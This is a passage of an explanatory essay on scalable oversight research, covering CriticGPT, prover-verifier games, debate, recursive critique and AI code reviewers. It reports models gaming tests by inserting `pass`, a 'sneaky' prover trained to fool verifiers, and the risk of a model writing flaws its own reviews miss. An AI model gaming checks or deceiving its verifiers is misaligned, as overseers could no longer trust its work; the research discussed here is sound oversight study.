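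So the person mostly filtered comments. This may be partly because people have less reason to look for more issues when a page is already full of comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a similar effect in an experiment where developers reviewed code containing planted issues. Those who saw an automated review before writing their own found hardly any planted issues that it had not listed.

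Human reviewers can still find bugs that much newer models miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested code-reviewing agents on real bugs from open-source projects. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, ranked its findings by severity, and its top five left out about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged. A rater who reviewed the code before reading the critique might therefore add more than CriticGPT's raters did, but the CriticGPT experiments used only the pre-filled form.

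### Answers that raters had called flawless

The team also ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large sample of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate test, a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without any critique and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

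The two rates come from different groups of answers, and the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out as faulty. The fourfold difference therefore doesn't mean that critiques make people four times as good at finding missed errors.

If CriticGPT flags 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers and reviewers downgrade 24% of the flagged ones, they downgrade 60 answers. That is 6% of the original 1,000, the same share that a second rating without critiques would find. If CriticGPT flags 500, reviewers downgrade 120 at the same rate. McAleese and colleagues don't report the share that it flagged, so the size of the gain is unknown. Even in the first case, CriticGPT would save a lot of work, because people would find the 60 answers by reviewing 250 instead of 1,000. The team also found that reviewing the critiques with the highest reward model scores first turned up more real problems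 and fewer hallucinated ones.

Nobody had planted these errors, so there was no independent record of which answers were faulty. Some reviewers may have marked down a good answer because the critique was persuasive. A fairer comparison would also have some reviewers judge the same flagged answers without the critiques. The result is good evidence that CriticGPT can find errors outside code, but weak evidence of how much it improves human judgement.

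### Does a critic report everything it could?

A critic is less useful if the underlying model can tell that an answer is bad but doesn't explain why. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing critics with discriminators, models that only judge whether an answer is flawed. On summaries, the discriminator's judgements were a better guide to quality than the critiques, and the gap did not appear to shrink with larger models. They took this to mean that models had relevant knowledge they didn't put into words. Critiques did better, however, on adding numbers and on a reading comprehension test.

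McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell tampered code from untampered code, partly to check that planted bugs couldn't be detected by signs such as a distinctive editing style. Small discriminators did poorly, which is reassuring, but larger ones did steadily better.

The discriminators' scores were a poor guide to how well critics found bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator therefore can't set an upper limit on what a critic should be able to report. The team tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out a model's knowledge, but left the question open.

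### Hard competition problems

In most of the CriticGPT experiments, the team assumed that a rater who sees more bugs will make better judgements. They tested this directly with programming competition problems, where automatic tests show which solutions work. Raters saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code.

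The critiques did not help raters significantly, even though raters became much less accurate as the problems got harder and so had room to improve.

McAleese and colleagues think the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage. ChatGPT could rarely solve problems hard enough to challenge the raters, so the team had to generate many attempts to get one that passed. The critic, an early version without the search procedure, had only one attempt to find a mistake in a solution to one of these problems. This explanation is reasonable, and it suggests that a critic with more computing power might do better. But the team did not study that in any depth, and their most direct test of whether critiques make human judgement more accurate came out negative.

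## Since 2024: how far a single critique can go

The CriticGPT experiments did not show whether giving critiques to human raters leads to a better model after training. McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that would check this by training one model on ratings from people who had critiques and another on ratings from people who didn't, then comparing the code the two models write. They didn't run it because it was too expensive.

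### What the CriticGPT team left open

Critiques could make ratings more accurate on average and still make the trained model worse in some respects. Suppose 10% of comparisons turn on a race condition, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program happen to run in an unlucky order. With these invented figures, a critic that never mentions race conditions raises overall accuracy:

| | Race conditions (10%) | Everything else (90%) | All comparisons |
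|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 60% right | 70% right | 69% right |
| Raters with the critic | 40% right | 85% right | 80.5% right |

But when the critic doesn't flag the race condition, raters who trust the critic now usually prefer the answer with that bug, perhaps because it is neater, so the reward model learns to prefer it too. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk, writing that critics may remove some human biases but may also introduce new and consistent ones.

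OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its rating process. Neither that announcement nor the company's 2025 report on code review compares models trained with and without help from critics.

The answers CriticGPT read were also short, averaging about 400 tokens (pieces of words) in the tampered training data, and none was a project with several files. Each of its comments refers to one quoted passage, which suits a bug in one place. But if one file stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars, each file may look fine alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't test errors spread out like this. McAleese and Trębacz write in their post that some tasks may be too complex even for an expert with a model's help.

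McAleese told IEEE Spectrum that critique is "not a strong enough approach" for bias and controversial subjects. One reason may be that the tampering method depends on planting errors that people agree are errors. A rater can plant a bug in a sorting function and know what a good critique should mention, but can't do the same with an answer about a disputed political question.

### Do raters just approve what the critic writes?

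Stephen Casper, first author of a survey on the limits of RLHF that McAleese and colleagues cite, worried that with CriticGPT, people's involvement might become perfunctory and the AI's biases might get into the ratings through its critiques.

The raters' habit of deleting CriticGPT's comments, including some of the hallucinated bugs, partly answers the first worry, because people who were just approving the comments would not delete them. But raters seldom added comments, so if CriticGPT overlooked a type of bug, they usually didn't add it. That is one way the bias in Casper's second worry could enter the ratings. The experiments also give little evidence of how carefully people would check the comments after months of this work. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies of such systems exist.

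Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, was more hopeful. He told WIRED, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that the work might lead to big jumps in individual capabilities and be "a stepping stone" to more effective feedback in the long run. The CriticGPT team's position is close to this. They call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they don't know when a further step would be needed.

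### Training answers to be easier to check

Three weeks after announcing CriticGPT, OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), with McAleese as the fifth of six authors. The researchers tried to make the solutions themselves "legible", meaning clear and easy to check, rather than give the rater an assistant.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a GPT-4-family model trained on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised solutions.

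The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives a role. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tries to write incorrect ones that do.
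3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data. They then restart both models from their original state and play another round.

The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution that scores 0.8 above average gets 0.8 if it fits the role and −0.8 if it doesn't. Any solution that scores at or below average gets −1, even if it fits the role, as a correct solution from a helpful prover does.

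OpenAI's example shows how the sneaky errors changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss this error. People got worse at spotting sneaky errors over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study may have had design flaws.

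The helpful prover achieved about half the accuracy gain of the model trained only for correctness, and people could judge its solutions as well as they could before the training. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". They were surprised that solutions that were easy for a small model to check were also easier for people to check. But training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and when the two were equally large, the verifier stopped improving from round to round and the solutions were hard to read.

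Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their sneaky prover could also help train critics by planting bugs. McAleese and colleagues wanted models to do this instead of people, because the bugs should then look more like a model's real mistakes.

However, the game needs known answers, while McAleese's argument is about tasks where nobody has them. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the game on only one fairly easy set of problems. The hope is that a model that learns to write checkable solutions in maths will do the same elsewhere, but they did not test this. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* takes up another of their suggestions, which is to let one model solve the problem in any way and train a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

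### What checkable rewards leave for people

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers is a simple case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the output instead of a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Where such a program exists, it removes much of the rating work that McAleese worries about, because it can check whether a maths answer matches the known one or whether a function passes its tests.

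Machine-checked proofs leave even less for people to check. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so a proof can be unreadable and still be sound. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, dividing the natural number 1 by 2 gives 0, so someone who meant to prove a theorem about fractions may instead prove one about whole-number division.

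Tests give less assurance because they cover only the cases someone thought of. The file-access function from the CriticGPT announcement could pass tests that included neither a symlink nor a folder with a similar name. Models can also exploit tests. In an interview with Latent Space, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes models that insert `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, where the real logic should go.

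Many tasks have no such check. In a 2024 comment that Willison quoted, Andrej Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Reinforcement learning has since spread to work that is harder to check, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. If the reward for that work comes from people's ratings, training can still reward mistakes that people miss.

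McAleese does not seem to have commented publicly on checkable rewards or scalable oversight more generally in 2025 or 2026, so his current view is unknown.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is one of the most direct tests of whether AI help makes raters more accurate. In it, people judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, had worked on GopherCite with McAleese.

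Their AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the majority vote of human raters was 71.3% accurate. Using the human vote for those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

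The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters did as follows:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly worse than no help |
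| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. When raters used the quotations to judge the hard sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

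This supports McAleese's claim that help can make people's judgements more accurate, which the competition test had failed to show. It also gives a reason to worry about critiques, because a critique is an AI's verdict with its reasoning attached. The comparison isn't exact, since a rater can sometimes test a claimed bug by running the code, while these raters had to weigh sources and saw only the sentences the AI was least sure about.

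The benefit also did not last. In a later round, when raters had more practice, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time across the whole set. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing raters the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Anyone who gives raters an assistant may therefore have to keep testing whether it helps.

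### Debate and critiques of critiques

McAleese and colleagues say a single critique may be much weaker than a procedure with several steps, such as debate. The DeepMind result with two opposing reports doesn't settle this, because neither side could reply to the other, and in the original debate proposal a debater exposes the other's lie by replying to it. Jain and colleagues also suspect that raters may have ignored the two reports.

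Most other experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these and reports that judges are generally more accurate with debate. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the judge's only adviser is often arguing for a wrong answer. A critic like CriticGPT has no assigned side, so these results don't show that debate works better than critique.

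Recchia and colleagues also describe a way debate could go wrong. A model asked which word is most likely to come next in a document may draw on many small patterns that it can't put into words. If it can make a neater case for a less likely word, training it to win debates could favour that word. They expect this to happen more often on harder questions.

FindTheFlaws addresses another concern about how researchers test critics and debaters. Most studies check only whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but a judge can reject a flawed proof because of a step that is correct. The dataset contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Like tampering, the notes let researchers check whether a critique names the real problem, and they cover much more than Python. In early 2025,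 experts outperformed the best models on some of the tasks, so those tasks are useful for testing with the experts' answers as the standard.

Another group has tried adding levels of critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, so a person who can't assess an answer might still assess a critique of a critique. The group tested this with people judging people, people judging AI systems and AI systems judging each other, and reports that it held.

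This would help most with false complaints, because reviewers at each level can check the claims made at the previous one. It should help less with omissions. If a critique leaves out a bug, whoever reviews the critique has to find that bug in the original answer, which is the hard task they were trying to avoid.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute is more pessimistic about all these methods. Pfau calls them "inadequate for scalable oversight, even ignoring deceptive alignment", meaning even if no model is trying to fool its overseers.

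### Critics at work

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", but their newer code reviewer is now in everyday use. It can read a whole project and run its code. When they gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Reading the whole project addresses one of CriticGPT's limits, since a bug spread across two files is hard to find without seeing both.

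By October 2025 the reviewer was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures show that engineers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how often the comments are correct, because people may act on a false alarm or ignore a real bug.

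Checking a comment can take a lot of work. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and only learned it was right after investigating for an hour. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer struggled to judge comments on code they hadn't written. A rater could confirm the critic's main complaint in the file-access example in about a minute, but if harder bugs often take an hour, raters will be tempted to trust the critic. Trębacz said some developers were already starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

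Trębacz and colleagues also re-examined a suspected cause of the failure in the competition test, the critic's small share of computing power. In the newer work, a reviewer with a small fraction of the code writer's computing power still found a large share of known serious bugs, and giving it more mostly reduced false alarms. As its computing power shrank, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

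This makes it less likely that critics always need as much computing power as the models they check. But the test did not repeat the 2024 experiment. It included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and a person had confirmed, which leaves out bugs that people can't recognise. It also didn't measure whether the comments helped people choose between a correct and an incorrect program.

False alarms are still common. *OpenCodeReview (2026)* compares several review systems on a shared benchmark. Its own system found 12–20% of the listed issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched one. Systems that found more, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, found 23–29% of the issues, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one. Some unmatched comments may describe real but unlisted bugs, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower.

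The same difficulty appears outside software companies. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code, which human reviewers rarely do. One thought a criticism was correct but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. Another comment reads, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." This is an informal version of recursive reward modelling, with one AI helping a person judge another AI's critique.

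OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code, so the model might learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to edits on AI-written and human-written code, and so far they see no serious weakening.

In some uses, a person no longer makes the routine decisions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a Codex mode in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or refuses actions that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox.
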